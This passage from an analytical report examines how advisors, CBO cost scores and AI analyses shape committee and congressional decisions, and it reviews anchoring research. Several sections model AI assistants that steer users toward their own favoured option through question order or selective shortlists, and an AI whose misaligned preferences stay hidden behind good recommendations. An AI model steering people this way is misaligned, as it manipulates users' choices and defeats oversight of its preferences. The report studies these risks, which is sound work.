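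With no further information, each member expects to lose 0.3, and all three vote no. If they knew which neighborhood would benefit, the other two members would vote the project down. But a politician who wants the project can commission a study that truthfully names one neighborhood that will not benefit. If the study rules out C's neighborhood, A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they expect to gain 0.05 and outvote C. The project passes whichever neighborhood the study rules out. Although each member votes sensibly given the study's findings, each loses 0.3 on average and would have been better off on average without the study.

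Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, this kind of influence always leaves a majority of voters no better off, and it can leave a majority worse off even when all the voters would agree on the decision if they knew the facts. Requiring more votes may lead the group to reject good proposals, but it also forces the politician to supply better information. When the voters agree on which circumstances make a proposal better, and a majority would reject it without a study, a majority prefers any supermajority rule to simple majority. If they would also all make the same decision with full information, they all prefer unanimity.

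The politician in this model cares only about winning approval. An AI system with no stake in the result has no reason to design such a study, though training or instructions that reward accepted recommendations could give it a reason.

### The case for deference

A committee can sometimes do better by letting a biased advisor make the decision. In the youth centre example, an advisor who wants 10 too much can give only vague advice, and the committee's average error is 14.5. If the advisor set the grant, the error would always be 10. Delegating is worse when the bias is large. An advisor who wants 30 too much would overspend by 30, while a committee that ignored the advice would be off by only 25 on average.

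Deference can also encourage an advisor to learn more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, advisors investigate less if they expect the principal to overrule them. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel made the best-known version of this argument in 1987, to explain why Congress sometimes considers a specialist committee's bill under a closed rule, which bars amendments. If the full chamber can rewrite the bill, the specialists have less reason to study the subject closely. A closed rule lets them keep some of the benefit of their expertise, and the chamber accepts a somewhat slanted bill in return for a better-informed one. This makes sense only if the specialists' preferences are fairly close to the chamber's.

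Deimen and Szalay (2017) show that deference can also have the opposite effect on learning. Their expert chooses what to find out, and learns only what serves the expert's own interests if given the power to decide. An expert who has to convince someone else may gather information that is equally useful to both, and in those cases taking advice is better than handing over the decision.

The argument from incentives seems weaker for AI systems, because software doesn't need agenda rights as a reward for reading forty files. The company that builds the system may need a reason to make it accurate, but a committee can provide one through a contract. That leaves the argument for deferring to an advisor whose bias is known to be small, but for most AI systems nobody has established that the bias is small.

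### Endorsements and other cues

*Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) returns to the setter model but assumes that voters know only the fallback, and are unsure both what the proposal contains and what the setter wants. Votes can't depend on details that voters don't see, so the setter proposes exactly what it wants instead of tailoring the proposal to the median voter. The outcome then depends on what voters expect. Much the same could happen in a committee that votes based on a summary, because the proposer has no reason to compromise on details the summary leaves out.

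Voters can protect themselves with simple cues. If the youth centre now gets 30 and a trusted colleague says the proposal is for more, a member who prefers 20 can safely vote no without knowing the figure. Voters can also use the cost of making a proposal as a cue. Successful sponsors of California ballot initiatives spent an average of $755,000 to qualify for the November 1988 ballot. Sponsors are unlikely to spend that much on a trivial change, so voters who are happy with things as they are can infer that they should vote no.

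Lupia tested the cost cue in laboratory elections. The outcome matched the choice a fully informed majority would have made in 22 of 40 elections (55 percent) without the cue and in 69 of 80 (86 percent) with it, close to the 92.5 percent when voters had full information. Individual votes improved much less, from 67 to 73 percent correct.

Endorsements also seemed to make up for voters' lack of detailed knowledge in a real election. In an exit poll on five California insurance initiatives in 1988, Lupia found that people who knew the endorsers' positions but not the details of the measures voted much like similar people who knew the details.

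AI may make a proposer's effort a weaker cue, because a polished proposal no longer shows that someone thought it worth weeks of work. An AI-written analysis can itself serve as an endorsement, but voters in Lupia's model know that the endorser is fully informed and perfectly reliable, which few committees could say of their AI system.

### Models of AI assistants

Two papers from February 2026 model AI assistants directly. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) studies an assistant that guides a user through a set of options by asking questions. Each question divides the remaining options into groups. The user sees only the average value of each group, picks the group with the highest average and continues until one option is left. The assistant knows which option it wants the user to choose but not how the user values the options.

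For example, four projects are worth 90, 60, 20 and 10 to a user, and the assistant favors the one worth 60. It can ask, "Do you want this project, or something else?" The other three are worth 40 on average, so the user takes the project worth 60 and never finds the one worth 90. Banchio and colleagues prove that the user never regrets an answer, meaning that they always end up with something worth more than the average of any group they passed over. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an assistant hasn't steered the choice.

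Steering has a limit, however. No sequence of questions can lead this user to a project worth less than 45, the average of all four. The assistant's ignorance of the user's tastes is a further handicap. If it always recommends options in the same order, there are users with whom it gets almost nothing of what it could have got by knowing their tastes. By choosing its recommendations at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, it can guarantee itself at least this share:

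guaranteed share = 1 ÷ (n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options. The bound is a share of what an all-knowing assistant would get, so a larger number means more successful steering, although the paper's abstract calls it a bound on "regret". It comes to about 11 percent for ten options and 2.6 percent for forty. In the worst case, the assistant likes every option equally except the user's favorite. If the user would accept only one other option, the assistant has to guess which.

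These small percentages are guarantees for an assistant that knows nothing about the user, not estimates of how much influence AI assistants have. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could do far better. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio argues against demanding full transparency because predictable assistants are weak. But users may welcome that weakness when an assistant's goals differ from their own.

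The results on hidden options are more relevant to shortlists. If users know nothing about the hidden options and won't leave, the assistant's best strategy is to show only its own favorite, which gives it complete control. If users can see the average value of the hidden options, and will leave when that average beats every option shown, the assistant does best by showing everything. So even a rough estimate of the thirty excluded proposals' value could protect the city committee, if members would act on it. The estimate would have to come from someone other than the shortlist's author, perhaps a second AI advisor.

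Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an advisor that may misread the list of options. The system forms its own version of the list, which may leave out some options or add others, and recommends the option it ranks highest in that version. The person asking sees only the recommendation, so a strange answer could come from a misreading or from different preferences. Their main results show which patterns of recommendations are consistent with stable preferences, and when an observer can work out what those preferences are.

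Good recommendations can hide a difference in preferences between an AI system and the people it advises. Suppose a committee ranks project A above B, and B above C. The system always mistakes C for B, perhaps because both concern young people. It recommends A whenever A is on the list, and B when the choice is between B and C, as the committee would want. Yet the system may rank C above both, and no one can tell because it has never recognized C. If an engineer fixes the misreading, the system may start recommending C, the committee's least favorite project.

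The error would show if the system were asked to recommend something from a list that contains only C, because it would answer B. Kops and Tsakas show that an observer can learn nothing about the system's preferences just from checking that it always picks something on the list, since it may have ignored all the other options. To identify the preferences, the observer also needs to know that the system preserves the logical relations between lists, so that it never treats two different lists as the same.

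Full verification requires a recommendation from every possible list. Ten proposals can form 1,023 lists, which is too many to put to a clerk but easy to put to an AI system. Forty proposals can form more than a trillion. The model also assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same list. Language models often vary their answers, and Kops and Tsakas leave this complication to future research.

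## How official budget estimates shape legislation

For about fifty years, the US Congress has relied on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate what bills would cost. The CBO has no vote, cannot propose a bill and makes no recommendations, yet its estimates have helped defeat some major bills and have shaped others from the first draft.

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 during a dispute with President Nixon, who was refusing to spend some of the money in bills he had signed. Joyce (2024), in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*, writes that the House and Senate wanted different things from it. Robert Reischauer, who later directed CBO, compared the House's idea to a manhole where Congress would drop in a bill, hear grinding noises and get back a piece of paper with the cost. The Senate wanted broader policy analysis, and its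 candidate, Alice Rivlin, became the first director.

### How CBO scores a bill

CBO starts from its baseline, a ten-year projection of federal spending, revenue and deficits that assumes current laws generally stay in place. A bill's score is the change it would make to that projection. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that analysts score each bill as written and do not guess how Congress might amend it later.

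Suppose a tax credit costs $10 billion a year and expires in three years. The baseline includes only those three years, so a bill to make the credit permanent scores as costing $70 billion over the ten-year budget window, even if everyone expects Congress to extend it. If the baseline assumed that the credit would continue, the same bill would score as costing nothing. The baseline works much like the fallback outcome in the setter model, because it defines what happens if Congress does nothing.

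CBO argues that its results would be hard to interpret if its analysts built in their own predictions of what Congress will do. It publishes the cost of some alternative policies separately.

The estimates account for changes in behavior, such as the possibility that more people may claim a benefit if a bill makes it more generous. But a conventional estimate assumes that a bill won't change the size of the economy, so it leaves out any extra tax revenue from faster growth. Congress can ask for a "dynamic" analysis, which includes such effects. CBO says it doesn't do this routinely because it would be impractical for every bill, most bills hardly affect the economy, and the effects are very uncertain. The law requires CBO to use tax figures from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, which serves both chambers.

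CBO estimates a specific amount rather than a range, and its analysts aim for the middle of the likely outcomes (CBO, 2025).

The law requires a formal estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, apart from the annual spending bills. According to Joyce, members introduced an average of more than 4,600 bills a year between 1995 and 2009, and committees reported only 531 of them to the full chamber. CBO produced an average of 618 estimates a year in 2000–2014 and 668 in 2015–2023. Joyce calls this a rise of roughly 80 percent, but an increase from 618 to 668 is about 8 percent. CBO now says it usually produces about a thousand estimates a year.

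Much of the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) influence comes before it publishes a formal cost estimate. Congressional staff send CBO draft legislation, and its analysts reply by phone or email with a preliminary figure. The analysts handle thousands of these requests a year. These informal estimates get less review than formal ones, and CBO keeps them confidential until the proposal becomes public. CBO acknowledges in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* that members sometimes change their proposals in response.

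Joyce considers this routine, bill-by-bill work CBO's greatest consistent influence on policy. Committees often rewrite a bill after learning that it would cost more than they intended or more than they think voters will accept. Sometimes the estimate shows that the draft doesn't do what its sponsor meant. One congressional drafter said that on tax and spending programs "you live and die by the score", according to a study by the law professors Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck that Sarin cites in *Broken Budgeting*.

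This makes the influence of scores hard to measure, for the reason Dür gave about lobbying. By the time a score is public, the committee may already have removed the provisions that would have made it alarming.

### Four episodes in health policy

President Clinton's health plan failed in 1994 after two unfavorable findings from CBO. The administration said the plan would reduce the deficit over ten years, but CBO estimated an increase. CBO also concluded that the transactions of the plan's new "health alliances" belonged in the federal budget. Although this was a judgment about classification rather than cost, it helped opponents describe the plan as a huge expansion of government. Joyce says the deficit estimate contributed to the plan's demise, which seems fair. The plan had many other problems, and nobody can say whether it would have passed with a more favorable estimate.

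President Obama promised not to sign a health bill that added to the deficit. A former Senate staffer told Joyce that this promise had "handed CBO the keys" to health reform. Congress kept its formal authority, but every expensive idea had to come with savings that CBO would recognize. Under Clinton, CBO's findings had damaged a plan the administration had already written, but in 2009 and 2010 they affected what drafters put into the Affordable Care Act.

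One result was a long-term-care insurance program called CLASS. *Gaming the Congressional Budget Office* (Saldin, 2014) describes how advocates for elderly and disabled people had seen earlier proposals fail because of their cost, and designed one that would score well. Enrollment was voluntary, and members would pay premiums for five years before they could claim $50 to $100 a day if they needed care. By comparison, waiting periods in private long-term-care insurance rarely exceed 100 days.

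Delaying a program's payments by five years can make it score as a saving. A hypothetical program might collect 10 a year from the start and pay out 18 a year from year six. Over ten years it would take in 100 and pay out 90, which scores as a saving of 10. It would then lose 8 a year, and the surplus would run out in year twelve, after the scoring window has ended.

CBO credited CLASS with $72 billion of the $132 billion that it expected the whole health law to save over ten years. It also warned that soon afterward the program would add to deficits "in a large and growing fashion." Most people ignored the warning, but Senator Judd Gregg led a group that got Congress to require proof, before the program started, that it could pay for itself for 75 years. The requirement did not change CBO's score. Nineteen months after the law passed, the administration announced that it could not find a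 workable version of CLASS, and Congress repealed the program at the beginning of 2013.

Saldin calls CLASS politically essential to the health law. That may be too strong, because on these figures the law would still have saved $60 billion without it. But the episode does show that CBO can correctly identify a problem and publish it in the same document as the score, and the score can still have most of the influence.

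When Republicans tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act in 2017, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the effect on insurance coverage as well as how much money the government would save. It estimated that the House bill would increase the number of uninsured people by 23 million by 2026, and the main Senate bill by 22 million. Cost estimates don't usually describe a bill's effects on people's lives, and Joyce calls the coverage estimates an influential exception. The House passed its bill before CBO finished scoring the final text. The Senate rejected the last repeal attempt by 51 votes to 49.

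The coverage estimates may well have been influential, since 22 million people is easier to picture than a change in the deficit. But a similar estimate did not stop the tax and spending law of 2025. Freking (2025) reported in *Budget office confirms that Trump's tax law will add $3.4 trillion* that CBO first estimated that 11.8 million people would lose coverage, and later put the figure for the enacted law at 10 million. That law also extended expiring tax cuts, so members who disliked the coverage losses had a strong reason to vote for it anyway.

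### What the rules leave out

CBO estimated in 2021 that a proposal for universal preschool would cost $109 billion over ten years. A four-year-old who benefits from preschool won't earn a salary or pay income tax within that time. The program might also let parents work more, but the conventional method excludes the resulting economic growth. Members of Congress therefore get an official figure for the cost of preschool but have to look elsewhere for estimates of its benefits.

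Sarin, a law professor who has worked at the US Treasury, argues that this tilts policy against progressive programs even though the analysts are neutral. The argument is strong for preschool and climate policy, whose benefits come late, but weaker for the system as a whole. Supporters of tax cuts have also long complained that CBO ignores growth, and the ten-year window made CLASS look much better than it was. The window seems to favor any bill that brings in money early and pays it out late, whichever party wrote it.

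Some effects on the budget itself don't count either. In 2025 Congress took back $20.2 billion meant for tax enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service. The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges that the government will collect less tax as a result, but scoring rules excluded the loss from the official tally. Under a rule like this, an extra tax auditor's salary is counted as a cost, but the unpaid tax the auditor recovers is not counted. CBO can mention such effects beside its estimate, but as with CLASS, members may look only at the total.

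There is a case for a narrow score, because estimates of how preschool affects adult earnings vary a lot, and an office that had to choose among them would soon be accused of taking sides. Joyce replies to the critics that a cost estimate is only one input and Congress can weigh the benefits for itself. That is how it should work, but an official number has an advantage over a benefit that nobody has measured.

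### Getting around a score

CLASS was far from the only measure designed around the ten-year budget window. Saldin describes how the 2001 tax cuts phased in slowly and then expired, which kept down their ten-year cost. President George W. Bush set a ceiling of $400 billion for the 2003 Medicare prescription drug benefit, and CBO scored it at $395 billion. Its first two years cost just over $10 billion in total, while the tenth alone cost $65 billion.

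Congress has also told CBO how to calculate its estimates. According to Saldin, such instructions changed the figures for the 2000 budget by $17 billion in the House version and $16 billion in the Senate version. A rule adopted in 2000 let members object to these instructions, and the practice has mostly died out. A subtler method is to choose what CBO analyzes. Joyce reports that committees and party leaders increasingly request analyses that they expect will favor their policies. Even if CBO answers every request honestly, its answers can leave a misleading impression because it did not choose the questions.

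The most consequential dispute, over the baseline for the 2025 tax and spending law, stemmed from the tax cuts of 2017. The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but the "Byrd rule" bars such a bill from raising deficits after the years it covers. Congress therefore made many of the 2017 tax cuts temporary, so taxes were scheduled to rise after 2025.

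In 2025, Republicans wanted to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent. Under CBO's usual baseline, this would be very expensive and would raise deficits after 2034. But the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee adjusted the Senate's baseline. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* explains that the adjusted version assumed the tax cuts would not expire. Extending them therefore counted as costing nothing.

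CBO published scores on both baselines. The figures for the finance title, which contained the tax cuts, come from CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025). The figures for the full Senate bill come from Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025), and those for the final law come from the Washington Examiner.

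| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | CBO's usual baseline | Senate chairman's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance title of the Senate bill | up by nearly $3.5 trillion | down by $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill | up by nearly $3.3 trillion | down by $0.5 trillion |
| Law as enacted | up by $3.4 trillion | down by $0.4 trillion |

The two columns describe the same taxes and spending. CBO also found that the finance title would raise deficits after 2034 when measured against CBO's own baseline, but not against the chairman's. Using the chairman's baseline removed the Byrd rule as an obstacle, and the Senate passed permanent tax cuts by simple majority.

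The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defends the change, saying that the baseline should include the continuation of the 2017 tax cuts and that, measured this way, the law saves $1.4 trillion. This baseline was probably the better forecast, since few people expected Congress to let taxes rise on most households. Joyce similarly criticizes the usual baseline for assuming that temporary tax cuts will end.

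Switching between scoring conventions can hide the cost of a tax cut. In 2017, the official score left out the cost of the individual tax cuts after 2025 because the cuts were due to expire. In 2025, the Senate left out the same cost by using a baseline in which the cuts continued. Using either convention both times would have revealed that cost.

Congress can also pass an expensive bill and cancel the penalty. A 2010 law orders automatic spending cuts if new legislation adds to the deficit over time. In August, CBO (2025) calculated that the new tax law would trigger $415 billion in cuts in the 2026 fiscal year. The government could hardly have carried them out, because the 2010 law limits the Medicare cut to 4 percent, or about $45 billion, and exempts Social Security and many other programs, leaving only about $120 billion to cut from everything else.

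It never had to try, because Congress set the running totals to zero in November, as it had done a year earlier. Many bills avoid the problem from the start because Congress often writes an exemption into bills that increase the deficit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation*.

### Rules, promises and trust

CBO describes its estimates as "advisory only". The Budget Committees enforce the budget rules and can choose whether to use CBO's figures. When they do, a score can determine whether a bill needs a simple majority or a larger one in the Senate, and that can decide whether it passes. The score has this effect because of the rules, so any other number the committees accepted would have the same effect, as the chairman's baseline showed.

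A large estimated effect on the deficit doesn't always qualify a provision for a reconciliation bill. CBO estimated that a higher minimum wage would add $64 billion to deficits over ten years, but in 2021 the Senate Parliamentarian, who interprets the rules, considered this effect "incidental" to the policy and advised that the wage increase could not be included.

Scores mattered so much to the Affordable Care Act largely because of a president's promise, not just because of budget rules. A similar promise caused trouble for President Clinton, who had pledged to use CBO's economic assumptions in his administration's first budget. In 1995 Republicans tried to hold him to that pledge because CBO's more pessimistic assumptions implied the larger spending cuts they wanted. The argument over whose assumptions to use helped cause the government shutdown that winter.

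When a score shows that a bill would break a rule or a promise, it is hard to dismiss because people trust CBO, and the office had to earn that trust. Rivlin had served in Democratic administrations, and many Republicans doubted that CBO would be neutral, especially after it questioned Republican President Gerald Ford's budget assumptions. They began to change their minds when it criticized Democratic President Jimmy Carter's energy plan. It then challenged Ronald Reagan's optimistic forecasts too. Of the ten people who have directed CBO, Joyce counts six nominal Republicans and four nominal Democrats. The office publishes the basis of its estimates and applies the same methods to rival proposals.

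Sarin thinks that scores have kept their influence even as budget rules have weakened, because members of Congress are used to judging bills by them and often refuse to vote before seeing one. Joyce, however, finds that CBO's influence on the overall deficit has been more limited over the past fifteen years because Congress has paid less attention to deficits. He also finds that leaders now rush some complicated and expensive bills to a vote without an estimate.

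These forces are hard to measure, but the cases suggest that scores have mattered most when lawmakers had already committed to a limit they did not want to be seen breaking. In 2025 the majority had changed its own limit, and CBO's widely reported figure of $3.4 trillion did little more than give its opponents an argument.

### Ending the White House's monopoly

Before 1975, the press and members of Congress could doubt OMB's figures, but they had almost no other source of estimates. OMB's job is to support the president's policies. In the terms of the earlier models, it had a near monopoly on information and a known bias, and Congress had no easy way to check its work.

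CBO broke that monopoly by giving a president's opponents official figures of their own. It also influenced the White House before it published an estimate. Former OMB staff told Joyce that they used to persuade political appointees to tone down their claims by warning them that CBO would soon publish its own estimate.

Unlike the duplicate bureaus in Eavey's experiments, CBO did more than repeat OMB's work, because it answered to Congress rather than the president. The Budget Committees protected it partly because a strong CBO made them stronger too. Two later episodes show how competition can still fail. During the debate on the 2003 drug benefit, the administration withheld its own estimate from Congress until after the law passed. That estimate was $534 billion, far above CBO's $395 billion and above the president's ceiling, and Saldin believes the bill would probably have failed if members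 had known. A rival analyst also does little to correct a mistake that everyone is making. In 2001 both offices projected ten-year surpluses of about $5.6 trillion, which made large tax cuts look affordable, and neither realized that the boom in internet companies was temporary.

CBO may now have something of a monopoly itself. Many think tanks analyze the same bills, but Joyce points out that they don't produce estimates for bill after bill with consistent methods, and that they often have a political leaning.

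### Experiments and state records

The evidence that scores change what legislators do comes mainly from case studies and interviews. Researchers can't randomly give half of Congress a different score, but they have run experiments on the public, which can at least test whether people respond to this kind of information.

In *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, Jacobsen asked 1,443 Americans in 2017 to choose between pairs of policies, such as a carbon tax and a biofuel standard. A control group saw only descriptions of the policies. The others also read that research had found one option more cost-effective, and Jacobsen randomly attributed that research to a liberal, a conservative or a nonpartisan organization.

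| Source of the research | Share choosing the "more cost-effective" policy |
|---|---|
| No research mentioned | 43% |
| Conservative organization | 47% |
| Liberal organization | 49% |
| Nonpartisan organization | 55% |

The cost-effectiveness claim was the same each time, so at least half of the nonpartisan organization's 12-point effect depended on its reputation for neutrality. People tended to ignore research from organizations on the other side of politics. These results fit the history of CBO quite well, though Jacobsen did not mention CBO to the participants. They were paid online survey-takers who answered right after reading the claim, without hearing anyone argue against it.

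In *Americans Informed About the Distributional Effects of Republicans' Budget Bill Overwhelmingly Oppose*, Hacker and Sullivan (2025) tested how real estimates of a bill's effects changed support for it. In June 2025, while Congress was debating the tax and spending bill, they randomly assigned people to see different amounts of information about who would gain and lose. The experiment was part of a survey of 4,500 Americans, according to Equitable Growth's *Americans informed about the distributional effects of Republicans' tax and budget bill*. Opposition was 47 percent among people who saw no such information and 65 percent among those who saw how the tax cuts would change incomes in the poorest fifth and the richest 1 percent. It reached 78 percent when the figures also included the spending cuts. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 20 to 61 percent.

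These very large effects came from estimates of changes in household income, not from a cost estimate. The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, produced the figures. People in the strongest condition saw accurate estimates that the poorest fifth would lose nearly 4 percent of their income and the richest 1 percent would gain about 4 percent. They did not see that the middle fifth would gain 2.2 percent and the fifth above that 2.8 percent. A chart that included the middle groups would probably have moved opinion less, so the 31-point rise reflects both the information and the choice of which groups to show. Congress passed the bill the following month.

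State governments look like a better place to measure how cost estimates affect legislators, because nearly all of them publish estimates for bills, usually called fiscal notes. But the available work mostly examines the quality of the notes. The Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *Evaluating Whether Fiscal Notes Include Accurate and Reasonable Estimates* (2023) compared ten notes on enacted bills with what happened afterward and found seven substantially inaccurate, mainly because legislators had changed the bills after the state wrote the notes, and Kansas does not update its notes. Of ten notes on bills that had died, three appeared unreasonable, including one that omitted a potentially large cost.

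The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy found that its state also fails to update fiscal notes when bills change. A survey there showed that legislators of both parties were generally dissatisfied with the notes. An outdated note could affect a vote if legislators don't realize that it describes an earlier version of the bill.

Boondoggle's *The Stealthy Way State Politicians Kill Bills*, a commentator's account, goes further and alleges that officials often inflate fiscal notes to kill bills they dislike. If true, that would be a clear case of an analyst deciding the outcome, but the evidence is anecdotal. A bill with a high cost estimate may also die because it really is expensive. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar bills that got different estimates for reasons unrelated to their merits, such as which agency wrote the note. None of this state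 work reports such a comparison or gives an effect size.

### AI analyses compared with scores

An AI system that helps to draft proposals resembles CBO's informal service more than its published reports, because members or applicants can ask privately how a change would affect the estimate, then revise the wording and ask again. CBO's analysts answer thousands of such requests a year. An AI system could answer that many in an afternoon, which would make it much easier to tailor proposals to get a better estimate. If the city committee's system counts costs over three years, for example, applicants for the youth centre may postpone replacing the roof until year four so that the estimate leaves it out.

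An AI analysis also needs a baseline, even if no one deliberately chose it. Congress and CBO argue about their baseline in public, but committee members may not notice the one in an AI summary. What happened to CBO's warning about CLASS suggests that a caveat further down the page would not help much.

In other ways, AI systems are in a weaker position than CBO. No law requires committees to get their estimates, and no voting rule depends on them. CBO also has a record of disappointing both parties, a director whom Congress can question, and methods that stay fairly stable from one bill to the next. A general-purpose language model may answer differently when someone rewords the request, and its maker may replace it within months, before members learn where it tends to go wrong.

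Congressional committees choose which bills survive, and CBO then estimates the cost of the ones they approve. An AI system that cuts forty applications to ten chooses which options remain, a power CBO has never had. The funding committee could give the system's ratings more force by announcing that it would fund nothing rated below 60. That would be the same kind of promise Obama made about the deficit, and applicants would start writing their applications to get a high rating.

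## Experiments on anchoring and on seeing the AI's answer first

An official score gets much of its influence from the budget rules and political promises that depend on it. Psychologists have found that an early number can affect people's estimates even when nothing depends on it. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which volunteers watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Each volunteer said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65.

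Psychologists often express the size of such an effect as an anchoring index:

anchoring index = difference between the groups' estimates ÷ difference between the anchors

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means people's answers moved as far as the number did. Unlike the weight of advice, the index doesn't require people to make a first estimate, so researchers could also use it to study committees that read the AI's analysis first.

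### Why an early number has an effect

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In later versions of this theory, people stop at the first answer that seems plausible. If anything between 25 and 45 percent seems plausible, someone who starts at 65 stops at 45, and someone who starts at 10 stops at 25.

Another theory, selective accessibility, holds that what people think about while considering the anchor stays in mind when they make their own estimate. A committee member who wonders whether the youth centre could really cost $90,000 may think of rent, insurance and evening staff, and still have these costs in mind when estimating. A third theory, scale distortion, holds that the anchor changes how people use numbers but not what they believe. After $90,000, a figure of $60,000 sounds modest, even if the member's idea of what the centre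 needs hasn't changed.

Researchers have not settled which theory is right. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) described the adjustment theory as having limited popularity and found no clear winner between the other two. According to *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025), experiments had refuted selective accessibility, and the adjustment theory had survived best. But the paper's own four preregistered studies, with 898 participants, could not confirm one of the adjustment theory's main predictions, that people with less time to adjust stay closer to the anchor.

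In one of the four, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true figure was above or below a certain number. Their estimates averaged 1,567 kilometers higher after high numbers than after low ones. People with a time limit finished in about half the time the others took, but the anchors affected them no more strongly. They didn't report feeling more hurried, so this was not a very severe test of time pressure.

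### How large the effect is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, gives the best overall picture. It reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a gap of that size between two groups means that about 80 percent of the lower group falls below the average of the higher one. The effect remains large after correcting for publication bias, which arises when studies with weak results go unpublished. But the results vary far more than chance can explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

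Anchoring is weaker or absent when the number is random, when it measures something other than the quantity in question, or when people just happen to see it nearby. The wheel experiment, the most famous demonstration of anchoring, therefore used one of the weaker kinds of anchor. An AI system's estimate of the youth centre's cost isn't random, and it concerns the quantity the committee has to judge, so it should have more influence than a number from a wheel.

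Comparisons between separate studies can mislead because the studies differ in many ways at once. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addressed this by varying the conditions within a single preregistered project with 1,968 participants. It also found that numbers had less effect when they were less informative about the answer. Extreme numbers had more effect, as did numbers that people saw while mentally busy with something else. People who thought they knew the subject well were less influenced. Incentives made little or no difference, although the meta-analysis had linked them to smaller effects.

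Some of the more surprising findings about anchoring have not replicated well. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that two large preregistered attempts found no effect from numbers shown too briefly for people to notice. Later studies of how much people would pay for goods have also found weaker and less consistent anchoring effects than the early ones did.

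### Judges and other legal professionals

Court awards resemble grant decisions more than quiz questions do, because the law rarely sets an exact sum. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 results from 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants in all. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| | A number compared with no number | A high number compared with a low one |
|---|---|---|
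| All participants | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All participants, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |

Training seems to offer little protection, since professionals moved only slightly less than laypeople. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the professional group included some law students.

The best-known study of legal professionals is *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Participants threw dice, which the researchers had secretly loaded, to set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. Those who threw a high number gave an average sentence of eight months, compared with five months for those who threw a low one. This result is less secure than its fame suggests. Random numbers generally have weak effects, and figures collected by Bystranowski and colleagues show that the article's three experiments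 had only 42, 39 and 52 participants. In each experiment, the plausible range for the effect reached almost to zero.

In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie provide much better evidence about working judges. In their series of studies, which involved more than 600 trial judges in three countries, misleading numbers affected both damages and criminal sentences. The meta-analysis includes four comparisons from this series, with effects from 0.14 to 0.95 standard deviations. Judges are clearly susceptible, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the case and the number.

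Evidence conflicts on whether also showing people an opposing figure reduces anchoring. In studies that compared a number with no number, the effect was 0.63 when people saw the number alone and 0.40 when they also saw an opposing figure. In studies that compared high numbers with low ones, the effect was larger with an opposing figure (1.18) than without one (0.84). Few studies included an opposing figure, so neither result is very reliable.

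### When following the AI is good judgment

People should ignore a random number from a spun wheel, but they should give some weight to an estimate from a usually accurate AI. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to researchers who treat the two alike. His main example is a 2022 experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted, with advice from an AI, whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases that matched this claim. In the test, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58 percent. When workers followed the reversed predictions, the researchers called it anchoring bias.

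Collins replies that people who have good reason to think an AI system is 85 percent accurate should usually follow it, and will therefore make mistakes when the system does. In a second experiment by the same researchers, workers who saw the AI's predictions did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong, but better when it was right. Measures that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

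A standard statistical rule shows how far someone should move. Suppose that a committee member and an AI system each estimate a cost, that their errors are independent, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The most accurate combination gives the AI this weight:

best weight = member's error² ÷ (member's error² + AI's error²)

Here "error" means the typical size of the error, measured as a standard deviation.

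| Member's typical error | AI's typical error | Best weight for the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20,000 | 0.2 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 0.5 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | 0.8 |

A member who always moves halfway toward the AI's answer gives the AI too much weight in the first row and too little in the third. We therefore can't treat a weight of advice of 0.5 as evidence of bias unless we know how accurate the member and the AI are. The calculation is harder if both rely on the same misleading application, because their errors are then not independent.

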